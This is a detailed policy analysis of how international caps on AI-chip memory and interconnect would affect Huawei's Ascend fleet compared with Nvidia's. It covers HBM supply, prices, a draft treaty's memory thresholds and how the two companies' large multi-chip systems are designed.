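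More memory helps training as well. When a chip runs out of memory, it has to discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, or move them to the host processor's memory and fetch them back. Pangu Ultra MoE needed both techniques, while the smaller Pangu Pro MoE fitted without either. For Intern Lumina U2, memory per chip was the main constraint, because the longest sequence a single chip could hold determined how efficiently the hardware trained the model.

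Developers can also design the model to suit the chip. The Pangu team simulated around 10,000 designs before choosing one. Cutting the number of layers from 66 to 61, with everything else unchanged, raised the simulated training speed by nearly 15%.

These gains are limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A fleet at 30% utilisation could at most slightly more than triple its useful speed, and in practice would gain much less. But even doubling its useful speed would offset a treaty that halved the permitted FLOP/s, and most ways of raising utilisation use extra memory, which a ceiling on speed does not restrict.

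## A ceiling on memory

Extra memory lets a country get more work out of a fixed amount of computing speed, so negotiators who capped speed would have a reason to cap memory as well. The effect of a memory cap on China is easy to misjudge, because China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make, but each Huawei Ascend chip has more memory for its speed than an Nvidia chip does.

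While China's memory shortage lasts, a high ceiling on memory would not constrain China, because it could not get enough memory to reach the ceiling. If supply later grew enough for China to reach it, China's fleet would have less total computing speed than the United States' fleet under the same ceiling, because China's chips use more memory per unit of computing.

Dividing each chip's memory by its speed shows the size of the difference.

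| Chip | GB per PFLOP/s at BF16 | at FP8 | at FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 164 | – | – |
| Ascend 950DT, announced | 288 | 144 | 72 |
| Ascend 950DT, as sold | 226 | 119 | 62 |
| Nvidia H100 | 81 | 40 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Nvidia B300 | 119 | 60 | 20 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 72 | 16 | 8 |

*The BF16 figure for the announced 950DT assumes half its FP8 speed.*

At BF16, the 910C has twice as much memory per PFLOP/s as the B200. At FP8, the 950DT that Huawei announced has 2.4 times as much as the B300, and the version it sells has 2.0 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on which Nvidia chip is compared. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 at the same BF16 speed, so the 910C has only 1.4 times as much memory per PFLOP/s as the B300. Rubin has less memory per PFLOP/s than the B300, and at FP8 the 950DT has seven to nine times as much as Rubin.

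### What training and inference use memory for

Training needs a great deal of memory capacity. A common recipe stores about 16 bytes for every parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient (which way to adjust it and how far), a high-precision copy of the parameter, and two running averages. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, this comes to about 10.7 TB, sixteen times what the finished model occupies at eight bits per parameter. It would fill 84 of Huawei's 910Cs or 60 B200s before the chips stored any intermediate results. Bandwidth is less of a problem, because the chips process a large batch of tokens each time they read the parameters.

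Prefill, the processing of a user's prompt, also handles many tokens each time the chip reads a parameter. If each parameter takes one byte, the chip can do two operations per byte read for every token in the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt therefore allows 2,000 operations per byte in a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and fewer in a mixture-of-experts model. The Ascend 950PR, as announced, needs 625 operations per byte to keep its logic busy, so its slow memory does little to limit prefill.

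Decoding allows only two operations per byte for each user, so an operator would have to serve about 125 users at once to keep a 950DT busy, and more than 300 to keep a 950PR busy. Each user also needs a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far and is read again for each new token. The chips can read the parameters once for all the users, but they have to read each user's cache separately. Decoding therefore needs both enough memory capacity to hold the caches and enough bandwidth to read them.

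A cap in gigabytes would hurt China more in training than in decoding. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's 2026 output with the Ascend chips that Huawei can make from Chinese HBM. Per gigabyte of HBM, Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much computing speed and 0.96 times as much bandwidth. If both countries had the same amount of HBM, and leaving software aside, China would be far behind in training capacity but about level in the bandwidth available for decoding.

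### Where China's memory comes from

Almost all the world's HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They took about 50%, 33% and 18% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026). Chinese companies bought heavily before American export controls cut off most of this supply at the end of 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts their total purchases at 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, so the 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million chips.

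Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumes Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million GB. Chips made through 2025 used about 122 million GB, counting a 20% loss in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after similar losses. HBM smuggled in during 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused to make another 150,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the whole stockpile in 2026.

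The next table breaks down the 2026 estimate by source of memory. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by 128 GB for the 950PR and 910C and by 96 GB for the 950DT.

| Chip | Likely source of its memory | Chips | Memory, million GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 96 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 55 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 23 |
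| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 8 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 182 |

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and XMC, a smaller one, supply about a quarter of the HBM in this estimate. Foreign companies made the rest. The figure for 2026 smuggling is the least certain in the table. Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the method highly speculative.

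In 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They judged LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory, unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei then used what Epoch AI believes is LPDDR, or something close to it, in half of its 2026 chips. The prediction looks better if it covers only chips with HBM, since Epoch AI's estimate for those is 750,000, even with the foreign supply.

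From 2027 most of the growth has to come from CXMT. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT will devote to HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Other Chinese chip designers also want a growing share of CXMT's HBM, and Epoch AI projects that Huawei's share will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would then make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, when its weak chips would hold it back more than they do now.

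Even the 2026 figure for CXMT may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. CXMT has reportedly begun making HBM3E, a recent generation, on a small scale and plans a large expansion in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Huawei has not disclosed who makes its memory, but if it got no usable Chinese HBM in 2026, Epoch AI's estimate would fall by 240,000 chips and about 14% in computing speed.

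Prices show how tight supply has become. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (September 2026) gave these figures for Huawei's cards, citing people familiar with the matter.

| Card | Earlier price, yuan | September 2026 price, yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 20% to 50% lower in increase terms, two months before | above 250,000 (about $37,000) |
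| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 in January | above 80,000 |
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 in January | above 110,000 |

The rise of 20% to 50% in the 950DT's price implies that Huawei was quoting roughly 167,000 to 208,000 yuan in July.

The 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more than the 950PR, although they share a compute die. Memory could account for most of the difference. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000. Epoch AI found that the 950DT might match the B300 in bandwidth per dollar, assuming a price of $20,000. At the new price of $37,000, the 950DT offers little more than half as much bandwidth per dollar.

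Demand is still strong. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2026.

In November, The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Stan, who cites the report, notes that its sources include smugglers and Huawei customers and that the full extent of the smuggling is unclear. If the report is right, Huawei's customers hold some of China's HBM as loose stacks, which inspectors would miss if they counted only finished chips.

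### When a shared ceiling would bind

Suppose a treaty let each country install another 500 million GB of memory of any kind on AI chips. At Huawei's estimated 2026 pace of 182 million GB a year, China would need almost three years to use up its allowance. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 are mainly B300s and Rubins, with 268 to 288 GB each, for a total of about 1.7 billion GB. Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers leads to the same total. If American companies bought Nvidia's entire output, they would use up their allowance in less than four months.

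| | China, Huawei's 2026 mix | United States, Nvidia's 2026 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Time to use 500 million GB | 2.7 years | under 4 months |
| Computing speed added by then | 2.4 million H100-equivalents | 6.8 million H100-equivalents |
| Gain from one more TB of allowance, once the ceiling binds | 4.8 H100-equivalents | about 14 H100-equivalents |

China's shadow price for memory would be zero until it had used up its allowance. By then, it would have added about a third as much computing speed as the United States had under the same ceiling. Importing Nvidia chips would use up the allowance sooner, but recent models would provide more speed per gigabyte.

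A ceiling on memory could constrain China immediately only if it were very low. An annual limit just under 182 million GB would be low enough, but it would leave the United States with about a ninth of Nvidia's current output.

### The shortage outside China

Nvidia is short of HBM too. It first planned to give Rubin Ultra a terabyte of memory, in 16 twelve-layer stacks of HBM4E. Besides that design, it was evaluating three smaller options in August 2026, according to 财联社's *英伟达据称测试降配版Rubin Ultra GPU，HBM短缺下芯片厂商如何破局？* (2026): HBM4E with eight layers, and the older HBM4 with either eight or twelve. Some samples had 192 or 256 GB, which is 11% to 33% less than the current Rubin has, according to 권's *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (2026). By September Nvidia was reportedly moving towards the eight-layer design (Wang, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory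 costs rise*, 2026).

The shortage will probably last. 财联社 cites a TrendForce forecast that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow 50% to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. Several cloud companies are considering using less HBM in the next chips they design for themselves.

A ceiling in gigabytes would constrain the United States less if its chips had smaller memories. Epoch AI's middle estimate for Rubin Ultra is 256 GB and 38 PFLOP/s at FP4, or less than 7 GB per PFLOP/s, compared with 62 to 72 for the 950DT. Nvidia would be reducing memory because of price, even without a treaty, so a ceiling based on the B300 would within two years allow far more speed than negotiators had intended.

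The drawback of using less memory is that developers may have to reconsider how many chips a large model needs (Li, 2026, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*). SemiAnalysis expects the money saved on HBM to go into switches and optical links so that chips can share their memory, 财联社 reports.

### A draft treaty with a memory test

One of the proposals that set a threshold for speed also sets one for memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) would require governments to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared and monitored facility. A set of AI chips is covered if it exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents of speed or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is the memory of 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place,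 if links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job.

Scher and colleagues think speed matters more than other properties of a chip, but they added the memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training, in which someone splits a large run among many small clusters that each escape monitoring. The limit probably helps because each cluster has to hold a copy of the model, or a large part of it. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model of 80 billion parameters. A developer could partly get around the limit by moving data to the host processors' memory, which would slow training.

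Since the two limits match the H100's proportions, they treat other chips unequally. The table counts speed at sixteen bits.

| Chip | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit | Speed when memory exceeds its limit, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | 11 | 8.7 |
| Ascend 950DT, announced | 32 | 9 | 4.6 |
| Ascend 950DT, as sold | 38 | 14 | 6.0 |
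| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 8 | 18.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 5 | 11.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 5 | 20.2 |

Ten 910Cs have a speed of 7.9 H100-equivalents and exactly 1,280 GB of memory, which is the limit. The draft covers only clusters above the limit, so this cluster is exempt until an eleventh chip is added. Clusters of any Ascend chip in the table reach the memory limit first, at between a quarter and a little over half of the speed limit. Among the Nvidia chips, only the B300 reaches the memory limit clearly before the speed limit.

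The draft also allows inspectors to measure speed by total processing performance, the measure used in export controls. By that measure, at FP4, five B300s count as 17 H100-equivalents and exceed both limits at once, and two Rubins are enough to exceed the speed limit. The Ascend results hardly change. Much of the difference between the countries' newest chips therefore depends on which speed measure inspectors use, and the draft leaves that open.

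Two eight-chip H100 servers in one room are exactly at both limits, so they are exempt. Two of Huawei's eight-chip Atlas 650E servers are covered because their combined 1,536 GB of memory exceeds the limit, even though their combined speed is only 7 H100-equivalents.

The limits also determine how much training can happen unmonitored. The draft requires approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at FP8 and 50% utilisation, would reach the first threshold in about a week and the second in about two years. The same calculation for the largest exempt cluster of other chips gives the following results:

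| Largest exempt cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 Nvidia H100s | 7 days | 2 years |
| 8 Ascend 950DTs, announced | 29 days | 8 years |
| 4 Nvidia B300s | 13 days | 3.5 years |
| 3 Nvidia Rubins | 4.4 days | 1.2 years |

*Exempt clusters follow the sixteen-bit count above; times use FP8 speeds.*

An unmonitored Chinese cluster would be a quarter as fast as the draft's H100 benchmark. Three Rubins would be faster than the benchmark yet also escape monitoring, because a sixteen-bit count misses most of Rubin's speed at FP8. The processing-performance measure would close that gap by exempting only one Rubin. Scher and colleagues treat their numbers as first guesses and would let a technical body revise them, so these results are a reason to adjust the limits as chips change rather than to reject the idea of a memory test.

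### Choosing a unit

A national ceiling could be set in HBM stacks, gigabytes or terabytes per second. The next table uses three caps of arbitrary size to show how this choice changes the computing speed each chip can contribute. It uses the speeds and memory that Huawei announced for the 950s, again at sixteen bits.

| Cap | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million HBM stacks | 99,000 | no limit | 126,000 | 284,000 |
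| 20 million GB of any fast memory | 123,000 | 79,000 | 70,000 | 170,000 |
| 1 million TB/s | 246,000 | 316,000 | 126,000 | 284,000 |

*Entries are the H100-equivalents that fit under the cap if a country uses only that chip.*

Stacks are the easiest to count, since three companies make nearly all of them and inspectors could record them at the factory. But their capacity varies greatly. Those in China's stockpile hold 16 GB, the 950DT uses 24 GB or 36 GB stacks, and the original Rubin Ultra design used 64 GB stacks. A cap on the number of stacks would favour whoever can build those with the most layers. For now that would be the United States and its suppliers, since Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

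Counting gigabytes avoids this problem and is simple to verify, because software can report a chip's capacity and an inspector can test it by filling the memory. But it treats slow and fast memory alike, which puts the 950PR at a disadvantage. Huawei's 2026 output is about a ninth of Nvidia's in total gigabytes of memory, about a twentieth in HBM alone, and less than a twenty-fifth in computing speed. China's output looks largest in total gigabytes, so it would also use up a shared allowance fastest under that measure.

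Memory bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second, comes closest to what limits decoding. A cap on bandwidth would favor the 950PR, which has slightly more computing speed per unit of bandwidth than the B300. But bandwidth is harder to establish, because a maker can run the same memory faster or slower, as Nvidia's lowered figure for Rubin shows. A bandwidth cap would also leave memory capacity unlimited, so a country could keep adding slow memory to train larger models.

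Capping capacity and bandwidth together would block the simplest substitutions, but would give negotiators two numbers to settle for memory alone.

### Memory that a cap on HBM would miss

Huawei's products show how hard it would be for a treaty to use the label "HBM", even though existing trade rules make that label tempting. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0, and Chinese reports such as 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) describe both as HBM that Huawei developed itself. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM, because the modules sit too far from the logic dies in a picture said to show the chip, and because their bandwidth is only half that of the 910C's memory at the same capacity. CXMT may also have made an intermediate kind of memory for Huawei that follows no published standard.

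If inspectors accepted Epoch AI's reading, a cap on HBM would leave out 96 million of the 182 million GB of memory in Huawei's 2026 output, and more than 40% of that output's computing speed. A treaty that defined HBM by the industry's published standards might also leave out the 950DT, if HiZQ 2.0 differs from them. Only the 910C's 55 million GB, or 30% of the total, would certainly count toward the cap.

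A newer Huawei design would make the definition even harder to apply. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) lists a paper that Huawei will present in February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip conference. The paper describes a custom memory made by bonding five whole wafers together, with the memory controllers built in. The design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, so at the same speed per line it would deliver twice the bandwidth without any increase in gigabytes. 王 cautions that nobody outside Huawei yet knows whether the design is meant for Ascend chips, and that bonding several wafers with few defects is difficult.

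American companies could use the same loophole. Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which has GDDR7, memory made for graphics cards. It matches the 950PR's announced speed of 2 PFLOP/s at FP4 and bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. Epoch AI would not be surprised if American laboratories were already using it for prefill. A cap on HBM alone would encourage both countries to buy more such chips and save their HBM for decoding and training.

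How far China could take this is uncertain. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no other Ascend with slow memory, although a severe enough shortage could change them. New model designs that need less bandwidth would make such chips more useful to both Nvidia and Huawei. LPDDR is also in limited supply. TrendForce expects a shortage of the latest type, LPDDR5X, to continue into 2027, and Nvidia has halved the amount in the modules that accompany its Rubin chips.

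Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of names by counting "accelerator memory", which would include the 950PR's memory whatever Huawei calls it. The term does not clearly include the host processor's memory. A treaty could cover that too by counting all memory that an AI chip can read faster than a set rate. A lower rate would leave less room for evasion, but inspectors would have to count more of the ordinary memory in servers. A rate low enough to include the LPDDR in Nvidia's Rubin modules would also raise the American total.

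## A ceiling on interconnect

When memory is scarce, chips can share it over fast links, so a cap on memory would make interconnect more valuable. Negotiators could cap interconnect too, but they would first have to agree on what to measure. A limit on how many chips may share fast links would break up Huawei's largest systems but leave Nvidia's current racks intact, while a limit on the speed of each chip's links would mainly constrain Nvidia.

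### What chips send each other

Developers divide a training run among chips in several ways, and some need much faster links than others. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average their gradients so the copies stay identical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, each group of 128 H100s must send about 810 GB and receive the same amount every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. That is only about 1 GB/s per chip, which the slower network between racks can easily carry.

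In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass each token along. Between two layers of Llama, a token travels as 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB, although the token itself takes only 17 bits. Tensor parallelism needs even faster links, because several chips share each multiplication and have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Designers therefore try to keep this traffic inside a scale-up domain.

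Mixture-of-experts models add more traffic because their experts sit on different chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the chip handling a token sends the token's numbers to the chips that hold the chosen experts and waits for the results. A model might have 60 of these layers and use eight experts in each. If each expert receives 7,000 one-byte numbers and returns 7,000 two-byte numbers, each token generates about 10 MB of traffic. At the 6,688 tokens per second that Zuo and colleagues measured for a 910C in prefill, each chip would send about 67 GB/s. That is two-thirds of what an Nvidia chip can send outside its rack, but only a sixth of the 910C's link speed inside a CloudMatrix.

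Weak chips need more interconnect because it takes more of them to do the same work. When chips combine their results, each sends about the same amount of data whether there are 70 of them or 200. Matching the BF16 speed of one GB200 NVL72 takes 231 Ascend 910Cs, which together would send 3.2 times as much data as the rack's 72 chips in the same time. Each 910C would need a link as fast as a Blackwell chip's, but its link is less than half as fast. Expert traffic is less of a problem for weak chips because it depends mainly on the number of tokens and experts.

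### From 72 chips to 8,192

All 72 chips in one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks can send data at their full 900 GB/s at the same time, which makes the network non-blocking. A network's bisection bandwidth is how fast one half of the system can send data to the other half. For the Blackwell rack, it is 32 TB/s (36 chips at 900 GB/s each). Outside the rack, speed drops ninefold to 100 GB/s per chip, and Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside.

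Copper cabling limits the size of a rack. An electrical NVLink signal degrades beyond about a metre, according to the Chinese trade report *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). Xu told Huawei's customers that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. In 2022, Nvidia designed an optical system, code-named Ranger, to connect 256 H100s. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia dropped it because the optical parts and two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

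Huawei took on those costs in the CloudMatrix 384. Its 384 chips can all send data at nearly 400 GB/s at once, so the network is non-blocking, and its bisection bandwidth is about 75 TB/s, more than twice the Blackwell rack's. The network uses 6,912 optical transceivers, modules that convert electrical signals to light and back, or 18 for every chip. Patel and colleagues describe the system as entirely optical, while Epoch AI describes copper links within each rack and optical ones between racks.

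The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the successor built on the 950DT, was to join up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Huawei can't keep a network of that size non-blocking, so it arranges the links in a hierarchy that it calls UB-Mesh:

- A cabinet joins 64 chips with short, fast links.
- Sixteen cabinets form a pod of 1,024 chips.
- Another layer of switches joins eight pods.

Data sent to a chip in the same cabinet travels a short distance over the highest-bandwidth links, while data sent to a chip in another pod passes through several switches that also carry other traffic.

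Huawei advertises about 16 petabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth for the full system, which Xu called 62 times what Nvidia's next rack would offer. This is 8,192 chips times 2 TB/s, counting both directions. It measures how fast the chips can send data into the network, which Epoch AI calls injection bandwidth, but data may reach a distant chip more slowly. If the network were non-blocking, its bisection bandwidth would be about 4 petabytes per second. Huawei has not published the actual bisection bandwidth or the speed between any two given chips.

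The difference could be large. If the links between pods could carry only a tenth of what the chips can send, and every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would average 100 GB/s, the same as a Blackwell chip gets outside its rack. Links within each 1,024-chip pod would still be faster, but for that kind of traffic the system would behave like eight separate machines.

### What Huawei has shipped

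The Atlas 950 is in commercial use, apparently at an eighth of its announced size. In July 2026, Huawei showed a working machine in Shanghai with 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets. In September it said that Atlas 950 systems had entered commercial use and that its cloud service would run on 1,024-chip clusters, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The service opened to overseas customers on November 30, as TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports.

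Two known installations are consistent with this. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, describes a cluster in Shanghai that holds up to 1,024 chips. Another cluster, in Shantou, started operating in November to serve foreign customers, but the report doesn't give its size. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also treats 1,024 chips as the current maximum in *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026). No public report shows a system with 8,192 chips in operation.

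A 1,024-chip Atlas 950 is rated at about 1,000 PFLOP/s at FP8, compared with 1,260 for one rack of 72 Rubin chips. Huawei therefore needs 16 compute cabinets, plus optical links between them, to reach about four-fifths of the rated speed of one American rack.

Huawei has also scaled back the next generation. In 2025 Xu announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips. The version that Huawei launched in September 2026, the Atlas 960E, has up to 4,096 chips, with a combined speed of 8,000 PFLOP/s at FP8. That matches the announced speed of the full Atlas 950, with half as many chips. The reason for the change isn't clear from public sources, but Huawei may have found that links between pods worked less well than it hoped, or customers may not want to buy 8,000 chips as one machine.

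### Whether size makes up for weak chips

The strongest argument for large domains is that they help serve mixture-of-experts models. Zuo and colleagues built a system for DeepSeek's models in which separate groups of chips handle prefill and decoding. Decoding spreads the experts over many chips, and the chips fetch cached results from shared memory over UnifiedBus. With more chips, each one holds fewer experts and has more memory left for users' data. The test's prefill rate shows that Huawei's links can support a large model of this type at a good speed. But Huawei ran the test with a partner company, and the test covered only serving.

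Epoch AI sees another reason this work might suit Huawei. Huawei says 96% of the messages are two bytes long, so performance depends more on how quickly a chip can send and receive messages than on its link's bandwidth. But the other 4% of messages could still carry most of the data.

Huawei has published projections for training on the Atlas 950, but no measurements. Xu said the full system would process 4.91 million tokens per second in training, 17 times as many as the CloudMatrix hardware. It would have 21 times as many chips, so each would train about 20% more slowly than a 910C. Xu did not give the precision, so it is unclear whether that would be a good result. It would be good at sixteen bits, where a 950 has about 64% of the 910C's peak speed, but poor at FP8, because the 950's FP8 speed is higher than the 910C's sixteen-bit speed.

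The projections for the 15,488-chip Atlas 960 suggest that larger systems lose some throughput per chip. Each chip was to be twice as fast as a 950, but the projected total of 15.9 million tokens per second was only 1.7 times the 950 system's throughput per chip. Other causes, such as a larger model, could explain part of the shortfall.

Larger systems are also harder to keep reliable. 陶 notes that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days. Optical links add thousands of parts that can fail. Huawei says it made these links 100 times more reliable by redesigning the components and switching to a spare path within a fraction of a microsecond. It promises 99.8% availability for the Atlas 960E, which would still mean about 17 hours of downtime a year.

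Epoch AI judges that Huawei's engineering could credibly narrow the gap in real performance, but that production results are too limited to assume it closes the gap. The case for large domains is fairly good for serving mixture-of-experts models, but for frontier training it rests mostly on Huawei's forecasts.

### Four units for the cap

A treaty could limit the number of chips in a domain, the number of optical modules, the speed of each chip's link, or the total link speed of a country's fleet. The next table shows how real and planned systems compare with two of these limits, set arbitrarily at 256 chips per domain and 1 TB/s, one way, per chip.

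| System | Chips in the domain | FP8 speed, PFLOP/s | Link per chip, TB/s | 256-chip limit | 1 TB/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 580 | 0.39 | over | under |
| Atlas 950, in service | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1.0 | over | at the limit |
| Atlas 950, announced | 8,192 | 8,000 | 1.0 | over | at the limit |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8,000 | about 1.1 | over | slightly over |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 360 | 0.9 | under | under |
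| Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,260 | 1.5 | under | over |
| Rubin Ultra, planned for 2028 | 576 | – | 1.8 | over | over |
| Google TPU v7 pod | 9,216 | – | – | over | – |

*The CloudMatrix speed is for INT8. The link speed for the Atlas 960E comes from Huawei's figures for the larger Atlas 960. For Rubin, Epoch AI uses Nvidia's preliminary 1.8 TB/s instead of the 1.5 TB/s on the current product page.*

A limit of 256 chips per domain would split every CloudMatrix and Atlas system but would not affect Nvidia's current racks. It would also affect Google, which relies mainly on its own TPUs. Google connects each TPU to its neighbours in a three-dimensional cube of 64 chips, and joins the cubes through optical switches into pods of 9,216. It would have to divide each pod into at least 36 parts. From 2028, Nvidia would have to give up the 576-chip version of Rubin Ultra.

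Small changes in the limit would matter a great deal. With a limit of 64 chips, Google could keep its cubes and Huawei could keep its 64-chip cabinets, but Nvidia's 72-chip rack would be eight chips too large. Nvidia would still have by far the fastest domains, since 64 Rubins have 17.5 times the FP8 speed of 64 Ascend 950s.

Negotiators would also have to define a domain. If a domain included all chips that could exchange data at more than 50 GB/s, a whole American data centre would be one domain, because Nvidia's network between racks runs at 100 GB/s per chip. The 25 Gbit/s test in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is even stricter. A threshold of 200 GB/s would make each Nvidia rack a separate domain and count the CloudMatrix as one domain. Huawei could then slow its links between racks to 199 GB/s, comply, and still have nearly twice Nvidia's speed between racks. A limit on domain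 size therefore also requires a limit on the speed of links between domains.

Inspectors can count optical modules as they leave the factory, and a cap on them would at first mainly affect Huawei. A CloudMatrix uses 23 modules for each PFLOP/s at BF16. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all were full size, they would use about 7 million modules. The links inside an Nvidia rack are copper and need no optical modules, but Nvidia's customers need them between racks. There, 100 GB/s per chip is the capacity of one 800 Gbit/s module, and a network with several layers of switches needs more than one module per chip.

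Huawei's newest design already offers a way around such a cap. The Atlas 960E replaces separate optical modules with optical engines that convert the signal to light a few centimetres from the chip. *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), newswit's copy of the company's press release, reports that 5,500 engines replace 48,000 modules of 800 Gbit/s, while TechNode gives 40,000 modules. Each engine carries 7.2 Tbit/s, as much as nine modules, so the higher number fits better. Huawei adopted the engines partly to save power, but under a treaty that counted devices, they would also cut its total almost ninefold with no loss of speed. Counting the bits per second that the devices can carry would close this loophole.

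**Link speed per chip.** Among the chips now on the market or entering mass production, only Rubin clearly exceeds 1 TB/s, and Nvidia would have to slow its links by a third. Rubin already has little link speed relative to its computing speed, at 0.09 TB/s per PFLOP/s at FP8, compared with 0.2 for the B300 and 1.0 for the announced Ascend 950. At the limit, Rubin's ratio would fall below 0.06, and the chip would be idle more often in any work that needs constant data exchange between chips.

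The same limit would also constrain Huawei soon afterwards. The Ascend 960 slightly exceeds it, and the company plans 2 TB/s each way for the Ascend 970 in 2028. Nvidia could argue that each die should count as a chip. A Rubin package has two large logic dies, so counting by die would give each one 0.75 TB/s and put Rubin under the limit.

**Total link speed** is the only one of the four units that both adds up across a fleet and tracks how much data the chips can exchange. Each country would multiply its number of chips by their link speed and keep the total under a ceiling. The table shows how much computing speed would fit under a ceiling of 1 million TB/s, with link speed counted in one direction.

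| Chip | Chips that fit | H100-equivalents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2.6 million | 2.0 million |
| Ascend 950, announced | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | 0.67 million | 5.9 million |

Huawei gave the 950 faster links to make up for its slower computing speed, so under the same interconnect ceiling, a fleet of 950s would have a twelfth of the computing speed of a fleet of Rubins. It would also be slower than a fleet of Huawei's older 910Cs.

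But China would take much longer to reach such a ceiling. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is about 1.2 million TB/s, and Nvidia's is between 5.3 million and 8.9 million, depending on the mix of B300s and Rubins. If the ceiling let each country add another 5 million TB/s, China would need about four years at Huawei's pace, while American companies would need 7 to 11 months if they bought all of Nvidia's output. China would also take much longer to reach a shared ceiling on memory.

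### Slow links to prevent large training runs

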